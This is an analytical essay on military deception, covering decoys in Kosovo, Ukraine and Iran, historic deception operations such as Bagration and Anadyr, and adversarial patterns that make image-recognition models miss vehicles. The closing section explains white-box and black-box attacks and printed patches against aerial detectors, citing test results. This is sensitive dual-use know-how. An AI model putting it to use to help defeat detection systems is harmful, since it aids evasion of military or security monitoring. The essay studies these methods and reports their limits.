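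NATO's investigators examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. According to The Independent, they found 26 wrecks, accepted another 67 strikes based on several sources, removed 19 as duplicates and could not confirm 60. Only nine had hit decoys. That is 5 per cent of the reported strikes, or 38 per cent if all 60 unconfirmed strikes also hit decoys. Some of the 67 accepted strikes may have hit decoys too.

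*Newsweek* took its much lower numbers from a NATO team that had gone to nearly every reported site and found little destroyed equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* objects that *Newsweek* had only a working draft from one part of the team, whose job was to study the effects of munitions on whatever equipment it found. General John Corley, who led NATO's assessment, said that the Yugoslavs had quickly removed damaged vehicles. RAND doubts that they removed many, because the team found no drag marks and the Yugoslav army had few heavy transporters and little reason to haul scrap under air attack.

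Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations also suggest that few tanks were destroyed, since it reported 1,025 before the war and 1,016 after it. RAND warns that the figures may be false and that holdings change for reasons other than combat. Even so, the number destroyed was probably much closer to *Newsweek*'s 14 than to NATO's 93, although NATO may well have hit many others that Yugoslav crews repaired.

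Decoys probably explain only a small part of this. RAND attributes the difficulty of hitting the forces in Kosovo to cloud, rugged ground, cover under trees and in villages, slow targeting, a rule that pilots must positively identify each target, and the medium altitude at which they had to fly. Most of the Serbian success came from denial. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, replied to critics that the bombing had at least kept the armour "in hiding, under wraps, ineffective". But the number of Yugoslav troops in Kosovo more than tripled during the campaign, and those troops went on expelling civilians.

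### Russia's decoy drones

Since 2024, Russia has sent cheap decoy drones into Ukraine alongside the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies into its target and explodes. Two of these decoys, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses incoming radar pulses and reflects them back towards the radar, so a small drone gives an echo like that of a Shahed. Ukrainian crews must then decide whether to use an interceptor on a target that may be a decoy.

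Maurin cites media reports that half the drones in these swarms were decoys. Other estimates are lower. The Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman put the share at 40 per cent in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* puts hits that month at 17 per cent of all drones launched and 28 per cent of the armed ones, which implies that about 39 per cent were decoys. For February 2026 the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, counted 5,059 drones, of which 37 per cent were decoys, mostly Gerberas.

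The price is less certain. Maurin puts both types below $10,000, and a Western surface-to-air missile at several hundred thousand to several million. Army Recognition's *Russia's low-cost Gerbera kamikaze drones break Ukrainian defenses* cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of $500–2,000 for a Gerbera. Either way, a $500,000 missile costs at least 50 times as much as the decoy.

The Gerbera's price matters a good deal for the cheap interceptors that Ukraine has developed in response, such as the $2,500 Sting drone. A Sting that hits costs Ukraine a quarter of what Russia spent if the Gerbera costs $10,000, and five times as much if it costs $500, though the difference is then only $2,000. In either case the Sting removes most of the decoy's advantage, provided Ukraine has enough Stings in the right places. Ukraine also makes its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air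 defences.

Russia has put explosives in some of its decoys. Kulakova, in *Russia Equips Low-Cost Gerbera Decoy Drones With Explosives for Nighttime Attacks*, quotes the radio specialist Serhii Flesh on Gerberas with warheads of 3–5 kilograms. A crew can no longer safely let a Gerbera pass, so it would have to use an interceptor even if it recognised the drone every time. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* (2026) describes a Gerbera with a seeker that guides it to its target. Rushton (2026), in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*, reports an enlarged version with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres. Russia may have armed the Gerbera because cheap interceptors had made decoys less costly to shoot down, or simply because it was already mass-producing a cheap airframe.

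Armed jets have since become a large part of the attacks. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jet-powered Shaheds and roughly 70 drones of other types in one week of late November. Ukraine stopped 77 per cent of the jets and 91 per cent of the others, so Russia must have launched about 1,100 jets and 800 others. The 800 included ordinary Shaheds as well as decoys, so the decoys' share of all the drones was probably well below 40 per cent. Jet Shaheds can reach 600 kilometres an hour, which a propeller-driven foam drone cannot match, whatever its radar echo looks like.

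It is hard to say how much the decoys have helped armed drones get through. Hits rose from 2–3 per cent of all launches in early 2025 to 17 per cent in December 2025, but Russia sent decoys and armed drones together, so nobody can observe how the armed drones would have fared without the decoys.

### Iran, 2026: real decoys and invented ones

On 4 March 2026 the Israeli military posted a grainy infrared video of a strike on what it said was an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?* collects the arguments that followed. Sceptics pointed out that the rotor blades looked the same before and after the explosion, and concluded that Israel had bombed a picture painted on the ground. Others thought the movement of the smoke showed that the object was real. A reader's note under the post added that the cool shadows would be hard or impossible to paint. The Israeli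 military did not respond.

The objection about shadows is a good one. Paint alone can show up on an infrared camera, because dark paint warms more in the sun than pale concrete does. But shaded ground is cooler than the ground around it, so to fake a shadow the painter would also need a coating that looked cold to the camera. The shadows do not prove that the helicopter could fly, however. A broken aircraft makes an excellent decoy because it has the right shape, the right radar echo and a real shadow. In June 2025, Janes reported speculation that Israel had bombed two unserviceable F-14 fighters that Iran had left outside their shelters.

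The day after the helicopter video, a supposed satellite picture appeared on Telegram. It showed two aircraft silhouettes on an airfield and, between them, a crater where a bomb appeared to have hit a third, painted one. Manojlović (2026), in *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI*, notes that the silhouettes were identical and far too large for the nearby buildings. The news agency AFP, in Dawn's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, found gibberish coordinates in the picture and an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools leave in their images. Other posts claimed that Iran had confirmed the trick, but Fact Crescendo Sri Lanka's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral "Satellite" Images* found no such confirmation. Fabricated pictures of war damage also circulated, but this one falsely showed a decoy working.

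Social media posts also claimed that Iran had imported 900,000 inflatable tanks and missile launchers from China. The Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es lists the claim as unverified in *¿Irán ha importado 900.000 señuelos inflables chinos de tanques y lanzamisiles balísticos?* (2026). The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026) found that a video of a tank inflating, which often accompanied the claim, was an obvious AI fake.

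Iran may have inflatable decoys even though the video is fake, but the figure of 900,000 is hard to believe. Israel estimated that Iran had about 470 launchers. If a tenth of the 900,000 decoys imitated launchers, Iran would have had about 190 fake launchers for each real one. If Iran had deployed all 900,000 and American analysts had mistaken only 5 per cent for real targets, they would have had 45,000 false targets, more than three times as many as all the targets US forces struck in 38 days.

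The best evidence that Iranian decoys mattered comes from US intelligence reports written after five weeks of bombing, which the *New York Times* described and Militarnyi's *US Intelligence* relays. According to these reports, widespread decoys and deep caves kept analysts from working out how much equipment Iran had lost. Decoys may therefore be one reason estimates of Iran's surviving launchers differed so much. The account does not give the number of decoys, and outsiders have had little chance to count them. Jeremy Binnie of Janes told The National that the US government had in effect told satellite companies not to release pictures of the conflict.

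### How decoys fail

Many decoys copy only a target's visual appearance. Keating warns that an inflatable aircraft alone will not fool a good radar satellite, and recommends pairing each one with radar reflectors and false radio signals. Heat is also hard to copy, because a stove in a plywood launcher may warm the wrong end or keep burning after a real engine would have cooled. A searcher who combines sensors needs only one such mismatch to identify a decoy. CEPA suggests that machine learning could eventually distinguish decoys from armed drones by their size, motor sound and flight pattern.

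Other decoys fail because nothing happens around them. A working launcher receives fuel, missiles and a change of crew, and its wheels leave tracks. Anyone who compares the pictures can spot a fake that sits in the same clearing for a month with no visitors. But this test is less reliable than it seems, because well-hidden launchers, like the one at the Iranian waterworks, show little activity too. The deceiver can also send lorries to the decoy, though this leaves fewer for the real launchers.

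The greatest danger for decoys built in large numbers is that the other side will learn to recognise them after the first exposure. Maurin expects a new false signature to work during a "window of first exposure", until the other side has confirmed examples on which to train its model. Maurin presents this effect on automated recognition as a hypothesis, not something observed in battle. If it is right, identical decoys will tend to stop working at about the same time. In the worked example, the other side could use a single captured decoy to train its model to recognise the remaining 79. If the share of decoys accepted as real then fell from 60 to 5 per cent, the share of reports that were true would rise from 27 to 82 per cent without any new sensor.

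Although this seems to be a reason to keep decoys in a warehouse until war begins, Keating would use them openly in training as well as storing many near the front. Keating argues that if China knows the US can fill its airfields with convincing fakes, it must pay for better ways to tell them apart or plan to fire more missiles, and that hundreds of decoys would take time to check even for analysts who know what to look for. This holds as long as each check is slow. A model that can dismiss a known fake in a fraction of a second removes most of the delay, and the owner must then keep changing the design, which makes each decoy more expensive.

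The owner could also exploit the model's training. If the model has learned to classify plywood launchers as decoys from the odd echo of their radar reflectors, a crew can bolt the same reflector to a real launcher to make the model more likely to classify it as a decoy too.

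## False stories aimed at analysts and commanders

Bolting a decoy's reflector to a real launcher works because the other side has learned what decoys look like. Planned deceptions also exploit the other side's expectations, in this case about what an army or a government will do next. The deceivers tell a false story through troop movements, radio traffic, leaks and diplomatic assurances, and aim it at whoever will decide how to respond.

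### How a deception plan works

Planners begin with the decision they want the opponent to make. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) lists this among the principles of American doctrine. Suppose the owner of the launchers in the wood wants a rival's drones kept away on a particular night. The plan then has to get the rival to send the drones north before dusk, not just to believe that the launchers are in the north.

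The planners then find out what the rival already expects. If its analysts think the launchers will head north because the roads are better there, the planners have to invent little of the story.

Next, the planners send signals that support the story through several channels, perhaps radio chatter in the north, lorries on the northern roads and a well-placed rumour. Under NATO doctrine, these signals should be credible and consistent, and the target should be able to check them with its own sensors in the time available. If the rival needs a day to analyse the evidence and six hours to move its drones, signals that begin the afternoon before the operation will come too late. One office has to control the story, because one careless radio message from the south could ruin it. Few people can know the truth, so deceivers often mislead their own troops too.

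Finally, the planners watch for a reaction. Extra reconnaissance flights over the north would suggest that the rival has noticed the signals, and drones leaving the south would show that it has acted on them. If nothing changes, the planners can add signals or call off the launch. This step is much easier for a state with an information advantage.

The planners must also choose how many options to make the opponent consider. In *Stratagem*, a study of surprise in twentieth-century war, Whaley (1969) argues that the biggest gain comes from adding a second plausible option to the obvious one. An opponent guessing between two equally plausible options is right half the time instead of always. Going from three options to nine lowers the chance of a right guess only from 33 to 11 per cent, and at least triples the work. Whaley recommends three in practice: the real plan, the bait, and a spare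 in case the opponent ignores the bait. Ideally, the opponent becomes certain of the wrong option and acts on it decisively.

A much stronger rival can cover every option. Whaley thinks this makes sense only if the target's survival is at stake and it is as many times stronger than the deceiver as there are options, so three times stronger for three options. Few states have ever had such a margin in troops. But if a rival has enough drones to watch three woods at once, a false story about which of them to watch is useless.

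### Why confirming a belief is easier than changing one

An opponent will hold on to an old belief more readily than adopt a new one. American planners call this the Magruder principle. Rein (2018), in *Weaving the Tangled Web*, a US Army collection of case studies, calls it the closest thing deception has to an enduring principle.

A false story needs fewer signals to convince an analyst who already leans towards it. Suppose an analyst considers each false signal twice as likely if an attack is coming in the south as if it is coming in the centre. Each signal then doubles the odds on the south. An analyst who starts at 4 to 1 in favour of the south reaches 8 to 1 after one signal. One who starts at 4 to 1 in favour of the centre needs five signals to reach the same point, and every extra signal takes effort and gives the deceiver another chance to make a mistake. This assumes that both analysts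 weigh the evidence fairly. In practice, people tend to read unclear evidence as support for what they already think, which makes the difference larger.

The Fortitude South deception before D-Day relied on what the Germans already believed. German planners favoured Calais as the landing site because it offered the best air cover and lay on the most direct route into Germany. Two US Army officers writing for West Point's Modern War Institute cite the choice of General Patton to command the imaginary army opposite Calais. The Germans assumed that Patton would lead the main attack, so his appointment supported both that belief and their expectation of a landing at Calais. After the Normandy landings, they kept reserves near Calais, waiting for a second invasion.

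The same principle explains why a Soviet deception in December 1944 only partly worked. Pirnie (1985), in *Soviet Deception Operations during World War II*, describes an attempt to draw German attention away from the Sandomierz bridgehead in Poland. The Soviets used real fighter aircraft and several battalions of infantry to make the false concentrations look convincing, and 15 officers arranged billets for units that did not exist. But the Germans could see that the bridgehead was the best place from which to attack.

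### Bagration: hiding the main attack of 1944

The Red Army planned such operations under the doctrine of *maskirovka*, which its regulations already covered in 1939. New regulations in 1943 required commanders to include it in their first decision about an operation instead of leaving it to camouflage specialists. Units up to division size mostly hid themselves, while armies and fronts (the Soviet term for army groups) misled the enemy about whole operations, and the high command did so about campaigns. *A Deception Primer for the Fledgling Red Army* (Glantz, 2016) describes the cover of an early Red Army magazine that called maskirovka the army's sword as well as its shield.

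In the spring of 1944, the German Army Group Centre still held Belorussia. Soviet leaders considered attacking south into the Balkans or north from Ukraine to the Baltic before they chose to attack Army Group Centre directly in Operation Bagration. According to *Analysis of Deep Attack Operations* (Connor, 1987), German intelligence had identified the two rejected options and was not worried about the one the Soviets chose. This was sensible because all five Soviet tank armies were in Ukraine in April, the terrain in Belorussia hindered large tank forces, and Army Group Centre had held its ground all winter.

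The Soviets had to hide the arrival of seven armies behind the two fronts that would lead the attack on Minsk. A directive of 29 May allowed large movements only at night. Small groups could move during the day, but only when the weather grounded aircraft. New units kept off the radio and away from civilians, and their pilots were forbidden to fly over German lines. Anti-aircraft crews had orders not to mass their fire on a lone German reconnaissance plane, since a heavy barrage would suggest there was something to protect. Front-line troops built defences and laid false minefields in the sectors they were about to attack from.

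Meanwhile, the General Staff ordered a front in the far south to simulate eight or nine extra divisions between 5 and 15 June, and one in the north to carry out a similar deception. The southern front had to guard its dummy tanks and guns with real anti-aircraft guns and fighter patrols, then photograph the scene from the air to check that it looked right. When the 5th Guards Tank Army left Ukraine for Belorussia, the troops who stayed behind followed a script to imitate its radio traffic, deliberately sending some messages in poor code. They also made tank tracks, broadcast engine noise and set up 17 false fuel dumps. Some of this failed, apparently because German agents reported the mock-ups.

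But much of the threat in Ukraine was real. Three tank armies stood opposite Lvov and held German attention until Bagration began, then led the next offensive. German intelligence correctly judged that they were there and would attack, and was mistaken only about which offensive would come first.

Pirnie traces the German estimates by date. In early May, the army's intelligence branch for the Eastern Front expected attacks towards the Balkans or the Baltic and relative quiet in the centre. On 20 May, Hitler transferred a panzer corps, the only mobile reserve of Army Group Centre, to Ukraine. In late May and early June, three of the army group's armies noticed preparations opposite them, two in considerable detail. On 2 June, the intelligence branch dismissed this activity as an apparent deception. On 20 June, two days before the first Soviet units moved, the high command still expected the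 main attack in the south. It did not recognise until 28 June that the Soviet units were heading for Minsk.

The Germans also underestimated Soviet tank strength. *Bagration* (Bilić, 2020) puts their estimate at 400 to 1,100 tanks, at most about a quarter of the true figure of about 5,000, and says they identified only three of ten tank corps. The military history site Globe at War similarly says the Germans missed some 4,000 tanks and assault guns, and the conference proceedings *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare* give the Soviet total as 5,200.

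The Soviets encircled and destroyed about 25 divisions, some 350,000 men. They would probably have won even if the Germans had been forewarned, but they would have faced more than the 900 or so tanks and assault guns that Army Group Centre had. Connor estimates that the Soviets had 1.6 times as many tanks and assault guns as the Germans along the whole Eastern Front. In Belorussia the ratio was nearly six to one, because the Germans had kept most of their mobile divisions in the south. The deception before Bagration mattered because it stopped the Germans, already the weaker side, from putting their few reserves in the right place.

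### Anadyr: shipping missiles to Cuba in 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union was the weaker nuclear power, and it had to operate 145 kilometres from the American coast. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted to place nuclear missiles in Cuba and announce them in November, when the United States could no longer prevent the deployment. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) describes the operation using American, Russian and Cuban accounts.

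Five officers drew up the plan by hand so no typist would see it, and couriers carried every message about it. The code name, Anadyr, came from a river in the far north-east of Russia. Troops received skis and fleece-lined coats, and missile engineers were told they were going to an Arctic island. When a general in Cuba later asked why his men had winter clothing, a General Staff officer explained that tropical clothing could have revealed the destination.

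Ships loaded under guard at eight ports, with metal sheets hiding the missiles and launchers from infrared cameras. Tractors and harvesters stood on the top deck. Captains learned their destination from a sealed envelope opened in the Atlantic, and many declared that they were sailing to Guinea. The troops stayed below deck for most of the 18 to 20 days at sea, in heat that could exceed 49°C. In Cuba they wore civilian clothes and moved the missiles at night, while their escorts wore Cuban uniforms and gave orders in Spanish.

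The Soviets and Cubans could not keep such large missiles secret on a populated island. The missile carriers knocked down telephone poles and mailboxes in small towns, and people talked. So Cuban intelligence passed accurate information to exile groups in Miami, apparently because the CIA did not trust them and would dismiss it. It also held back some 17,000 letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles, then let them through in late September. The CIA ignored the letters, along with exile reports that mixed true sightings with tales of Mongolian and Chinese soldiers. Hansen warns that the evidence for this part of the plan comes from one former Cuban intelligence officer, so the Cubans' motive is less certain than the CIA's response.

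Soviet diplomats told the Americans directly that there would be no such missiles in Cuba. A formal US intelligence estimate of 19 September wrongly judged that Moscow was unlikely to base missiles there, and the deception protected this belief. By late October about 41,900 Soviet personnel were in Cuba, four times the American estimate. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) note in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that the Americans knew such missiles existed but were surprised that Moscow dared to send them.

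The deception failed at the launch sites. The first missiles had arrived on 8 September, and the first confirmation of them came on 14 October, when an American U-2 spy plane took 928 pictures of the area around San Cristóbal in six minutes. Each launcher needed concrete slabs, fuel trucks, buildings and hundreds of metres of thick cable, and Cuba had few woods to hide all this in. A senior Soviet official had assured colleagues that the missiles would blend in with the palm trees, and nobody seems to have challenged him effectively. The troops began to hide the missiles from aircraft only after President Kennedy had publicly revealed them on 22 October.

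In the eight days between the flight and Kennedy's speech, the story worked against the Soviets. On 17 October a Soviet officer brought a personal assurance from Khrushchev that no such missiles would go to Cuba. The Americans already had the photographs, and they planned their response while Soviet leaders believed the secret was safe.

Even then, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, American aircraft found five of the six launch positions but never the sixth. If Kennedy had bombed the known sites, as some advisers urged, missiles at the sixth could have survived and been used to retaliate. The danger was less immediate than this suggests, because only about half of the 36 medium-range missiles were ready to be fuelled, and fuelling took 18 hours.

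A deception must benefit the deceiver through the opponent's actions. By that standard, Anadyr gained the Soviets five weeks, but they needed a few more. Hansen thinks that analysts trained to look for deception could have found the missiles long before the U-2 did. American listeners had noticed ships declaring false ports and less cargo than they could carry, and the unusually large hatches on one freighter led some experts to suspect that it was carrying missiles. But those clues look clearer now than they did among thousands of false reports.

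### Whaley's cases and the failures nobody recorded

Bagration and Anadyr are famous partly because they fooled so many people. Whaley's *Stratagem* was an early attempt to look beyond the famous examples. It covers 115 operations between 1914 and 1968. Only six came to Whaley's attention already labelled as deceptions. Whaley found the rest by looking for accounts of surprise and then searching for signs that deception had caused it. Whaley concluded that the deceiver is "almost always successful regardless of the sophistication of his victim".

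This way of finding cases makes the conclusion much weaker than it sounds. Successful deception produces surprise, so a search that begins with cases of surprise will miss many failures. A false radio net that the enemy never heard, or heard and ignored, may leave no trace in the enemy's archives. In July 1942, for example, two Soviet fronts used more than 800 mock-ups and seven companies of troops to fake a concentration of forces west of Moscow, but the offensive it supported made little progress. We know about this deception from Soviet records rather than from any German surprise.

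The bias can be large. Suppose armies attempt 200 deceptions and half of them work. If historians notice 80 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures, they will record 80 successes and 10 failures. The apparent success rate will be 89 per cent instead of the true 50 per cent.

The study's casualty evidence has a similar problem. Whaley examined how surprise affects losses, but treated a very lopsided casualty count as a clue that surprise or deception had occurred. Battles in which the defender lost far more men than the attacker were therefore more likely to be counted as surprises. A casualty ratio from these cases probably exaggerates the effect of surprise, and it can't be used to separate the effect of deception from that of greater numbers or better troops.

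Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, avoids the bias toward striking cases by drawing 40 historical battles at random. On this evidence, deception appeared in 30 to 53 per cent of military operations, compared with earlier estimates of more than 80 per cent. This suggests that collections of striking cases give a poor picture of ordinary war. The finding covers only how often commanders try deception, and nobody has a reliable figure for how often it works. Whaley's cases show only that it has worked many times, including against people who were good at it themselves.

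### Ukraine and Iran: old methods under new sensors

A cover story can fool some audiences but not others. Russia disguised its build-up for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as exercises, much as Germany had done in 1941. The United States saw through this and warned publicly that an attack was coming, but many others doubted the warning.

Smaller deceptions have continued during the war. Before a Ukrainian attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recorded Ukrainian voices. Dozens of armed ground robots then attacked elsewhere, with more drones overhead, and took the trench without any soldiers crossing the line. The Russians had never faced such an assault, so the recordings may have contributed only a little to its success.

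Maurin's fake radio call about the trench at Kotlyne, near Pokrovsk, went through every step of a deception plan in two minutes, from choosing the desired reaction to recording it with a drone. Maurin says the unit later used the method to protect people too, by pretending to hold ground while it evacuated survivors elsewhere. The Russian soldiers might have left their bunker at that moment by chance, but the later uses make chance less likely to be the whole explanation.

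The stronger side also used deception in the February 2026 attack on Iran. According to NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026), Israeli generals kept their cars out of their usual places at headquarters the night before, because Iranian spotters might have taken cars there as a sign of war. American warplanes had stood in southern Israel for days to draw the attention of anyone studying satellite pictures, while Israel prepared its own jets at a base in the north. Ynet's *Not just missiles and jets* also describes inflatable aircraft and staged movements of armoured vehicles, meant to look like training or defensive preparations. It says that President Trump's public statements gave a false impression of progress in negotiations.

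NPR's account comes from an unnamed Israeli defence official, and both outlets describe the deceivers' actions but not what Iranian analysts concluded. Trump's statements may also have been sincere when he made them. Still, the plan followed the usual pattern, in that Iran could see forces gathering, so the false story was about their purpose and timing.

Israel also had an unusual chance to watch for reactions. The same official said that Israel had hacked traffic cameras in Tehran and used them to locate Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A deceiver could use such cameras to see whether officials are keeping to their routines or heading for shelters, and so judge whether they still believe the story. By contrast, Pirnie found no evidence that the Soviets in 1944 had any source comparable to Ultra, the Allied reading of German coded messages. They had to rely on their own reconnaissance,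 the results of battles and the questioning of captured officers. A weaker state today is usually in a similar position, and may not learn that its story has failed until it is attacked.

### Human expectations and trained models

Some of these stories might not mislead a machine-learning model that predicts an opponent's next move from its past behaviour, because they depend on feelings that a model does not have. Hitler would accept almost any losses to hold territory, and his advisers kept expecting the Soviet Union to run out of men, so both were inclined to believe low estimates of Soviet strength. A personal assurance from a friendly envoy also works partly because the recipient trusts the envoy and wants to avoid a crisis.

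Other methods exploit patterns, and a model could be just as vulnerable to them. German analysts watched the tank armies because these had led previous Soviet offensives. A model trained on those offensives would probably learn to give them the same weight, and radio traffic imitating a tank army that had left Ukraine would then push its forecast towards the south. Similarly, if generals' cars had filled the headquarters car park on the eve of earlier attacks, a model might treat their absence as evidence of peace, perhaps with more confidence than a human spotter who considered that the generals might have come by taxi.

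A deceiver can also create the pattern. Before the 1973 war, Egypt lulled Israel with manoeuvres that looked like earlier exercises. Suppose a state holds 20 exercises near a border and none leads to an attack. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple statistical method, adds one to the number of attacks and two to the number of exercises, which gives a chance of 1 in 22, or about 5 per cent, that the next exercise will lead to an attack. This estimate is reasonable given the record, but a state that planned the record in advance can exploit it. A human analyst can make the same mistake, but may also ask why the exercises are becoming more frequent.

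Anadyr would have been hard for a model in a different way, because there was no earlier example of Soviet missiles in Cuba to learn from. A model that weighted sources by their past accuracy would also have discounted the Miami exiles, who had previously reported nonexistent weapons in caves. But a model could have read all 17,000 letters and compared the places and dates in them. If dozens of people who did not know each other had described long, canvas-covered loads on the same road on the same night, their poor reputation as a group would have mattered much less. Cuban intelligence could release the letters safely because it expected the CIA to dismiss them without such a comparison.

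The officers writing for the Modern War Institute expect AI tools to perform poorly when something outside their training data changes the meaning of a situation. They recommend feeding these tools accurate but misleading data, or enough false signals that the enemy stops trusting the tools. However, their historical evidence comes from human commanders at Cannae and in Normandy, and the reaction Maurin saw at Kotlyne was also human. The expectation that a false story of this kind will fool a model in war still rests mostly on reasoning.

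More data might not have saved the Germans in June 1944. A model that combined the reports of the three armies opposite the Soviet build-up might have given Belorussia more weight than Hitler's staff did. But the Soviets had staged false concentrations before, so a model that took those into account might also have classed the preparations as another fake. Even with the right forecast on 2 June, Hitler would have had to bring back the panzer corps he had sent to Ukraine two weeks earlier.

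## Patterns that make image-recognition models fail

Most of the deceptions described so far could fool a person as well as a machine-learning model, but an adversarial pattern targets only the model. For example, a sheet of coloured blotches on the roof of a truck may stop a model from reporting the truck, even though a person would see both the truck and the sheet.

### Why a meaningless pattern can change the answer

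An image-recognition model turns the numbers that make up a picture into a confidence score, such as 88 per cent that the picture shows a launcher. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the scores match the labels on the training pictures. The model can use any pattern in the pixels that improves the match, including faint textures that people never notice, and need not use the wheels or missile tube that a person would look for.

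Suppose a simple model takes 10,000 pixel brightnesses, each between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a parameter of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. A total of 2 means 88 per cent confidence and a total of −2 means 12 per cent. If someone changes every pixel by 0.04 at random, up or down, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.04. But someone who knows the parameters can change every pixel by the same 0.04 in whichever direction lowers the total. A total of 2 then falls by 4 to −2, and the confidence drops from 88 to 12 per cent, though a person would hardly see the difference.

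A launcher crew cannot retouch every pixel of a rival's satellite photograph, but it can change a small share of the pixels a lot by putting a printed sheet on the truck. In the example, changing 800 pixels, or 8 per cent of the picture, by 0.5 each also lowers the total by 4. Real models are far more complicated, but an attacker who has one can still calculate how changing each pixel would affect the score.

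### One pattern for many views

The crew does not know where the camera will be, so its pattern has to work from many heights and angles and in different light. Researchers treat this as an optimisation problem. They look for the pattern P that minimises the model's average confidence over n views:

(C(P, v₁) + C(P, v₂) + … + C(P, vₙ)) ÷ n

Here C(P, v) is the model's confidence that the vehicle is present in view v when it carries pattern P. A printer must also be able to produce every colour in P.

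A pattern can lower a model's average confidence without hiding the vehicle. Suppose a model reports anything it is at least 50 per cent confident about. One pattern cuts its confidence to zero in one view out of ten but leaves it at 90 per cent in the other nine, for an average of 81 per cent. Another cuts it to 60 per cent in all ten. The second pattern scores better under the formula, even though the model reports the vehicle in every view and the first pattern hides it in one. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *R-PGA*, saying that patterns from earlier work kept failing in certain views. Their method gives those views more weight.

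A single pattern used for every vehicle and view also works less well than patterns tailored to each picture. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested this on simulated overhead pictures of vehicles, using a model that labels each pixel as vehicle or background. When they computed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 pictures, the model missed the vehicle in all 24. A single printable pattern succeeded in 10. The tailored patterns also made the model mislabel 26 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal, compared with 3 per cent for the single pattern. A picture in which a model misses a vehicle may therefore show a pattern that works only in that picture.

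### What the attacker knows about the model

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including every parameter. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model and must train a stand-in, compute a pattern against that, and hope the pattern transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target. Patterns can transfer because models trained on similar pictures tend to pick up similar cues.

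In a RAND experiment published in 2022 as *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a simple model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and it classified 73 per cent of them correctly. They then altered the photographs, assuming five different levels of knowledge.

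| What the attacker has | Model's accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Neither the model's design nor its training pictures | 18% |
| The training pictures only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The design and the training pictures | 10% |
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |

Secrecy protected the model very little. Even an attacker with no inside knowledge reduced its accuracy to about the 10 per cent expected from random guessing among ten categories. Keeping spare models to swap in after a theft did not help much either, because the team had to divide the training pictures among them. This made each of the three models weaker than the original, and under a black-box attack each was right only 10 to 12 per cent of the time.

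The team got these alarming numbers by changing the picture files directly, so the numbers do not apply to a real launcher in a wood. Changing the files in practice would require breaking into the rival's computers, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an intruder who got that far could do much worse damage. They also warn that the results come from a simple model and would differ for others.

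### Printed patterns seen from above

Printing a pattern and photographing it from the air is a much harder test. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed sheets on car roofs or laid strips on the ground around the cars. They filmed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. Their white-box attack targeted a single car detector.

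The detector's confidence fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its former level, depending on the car, the light and the placement. If the detector reports anything above 50 per cent, it would miss a car whose score fell from 90 to 18, the low end of that range, but still report one whose score fell to about 67, the high end. One white car kept 29 per cent of its score when parked in the sun on the street but 75 per cent in the car park.

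The best place for the pattern also differed between simulation and physical tests. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) found that, in simulation, strips around the car cut the detector's confidence by 86 per cent and a roof sheet cut it by 73 per cent. When the patterns were printed, the roof sheet did better. With a grey car parked in the sun, it cut confidence by 75 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the strips. For the white car, the figures were 71 and 25 per cent. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which small errors or a change of viewpoint can spoil, whereas a roof sheet moves with the car. This explanation is plausible, but the printed results in the 2026 paper come from Du and colleagues' 2021 test, so the physical evidence for it is only as strong as that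 test.

In Woo and Lee's simulation, a sheet of random colours on the car's roof also produced much of the effect of the computed pattern. The detector's average precision, a score that falls when it misses cars or reports ones that are not there, was 56 per cent on clean pictures and 6 per cent with the computed sheet. The random sheet brought it down to 20 per cent, so about 36 of the 50 points would have been lost without the computed pattern. On their other measure, the drop in the detector's confidence, the random sheet had about two-fifths of the computed sheet's effect.

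The RAND team got much worse results with printed patterns. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which the team drove a Jeep carrying printed squares about 1.2 metres wide around a property in the Californian desert while a drone filmed from up to 120 metres. The patterns had worked well when the team inserted them digitally into pictures, but the team could not find one frame in 22 film sequences in which the printed versions worked as intended. In what appears to be an account of the same test, Zhang and colleagues report some effect below about 30 metres, where the models sometimes mistook the Jeep for two objects, an error that hardly hides it.

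The team thinks size was the main reason. In a digital test, shrinking either the pattern or the picture to 89.5 per cent of its original size removed the effect completely. The pattern would shrink by about that much in a drone's image if the drone climbed from 100 to 112 metres.

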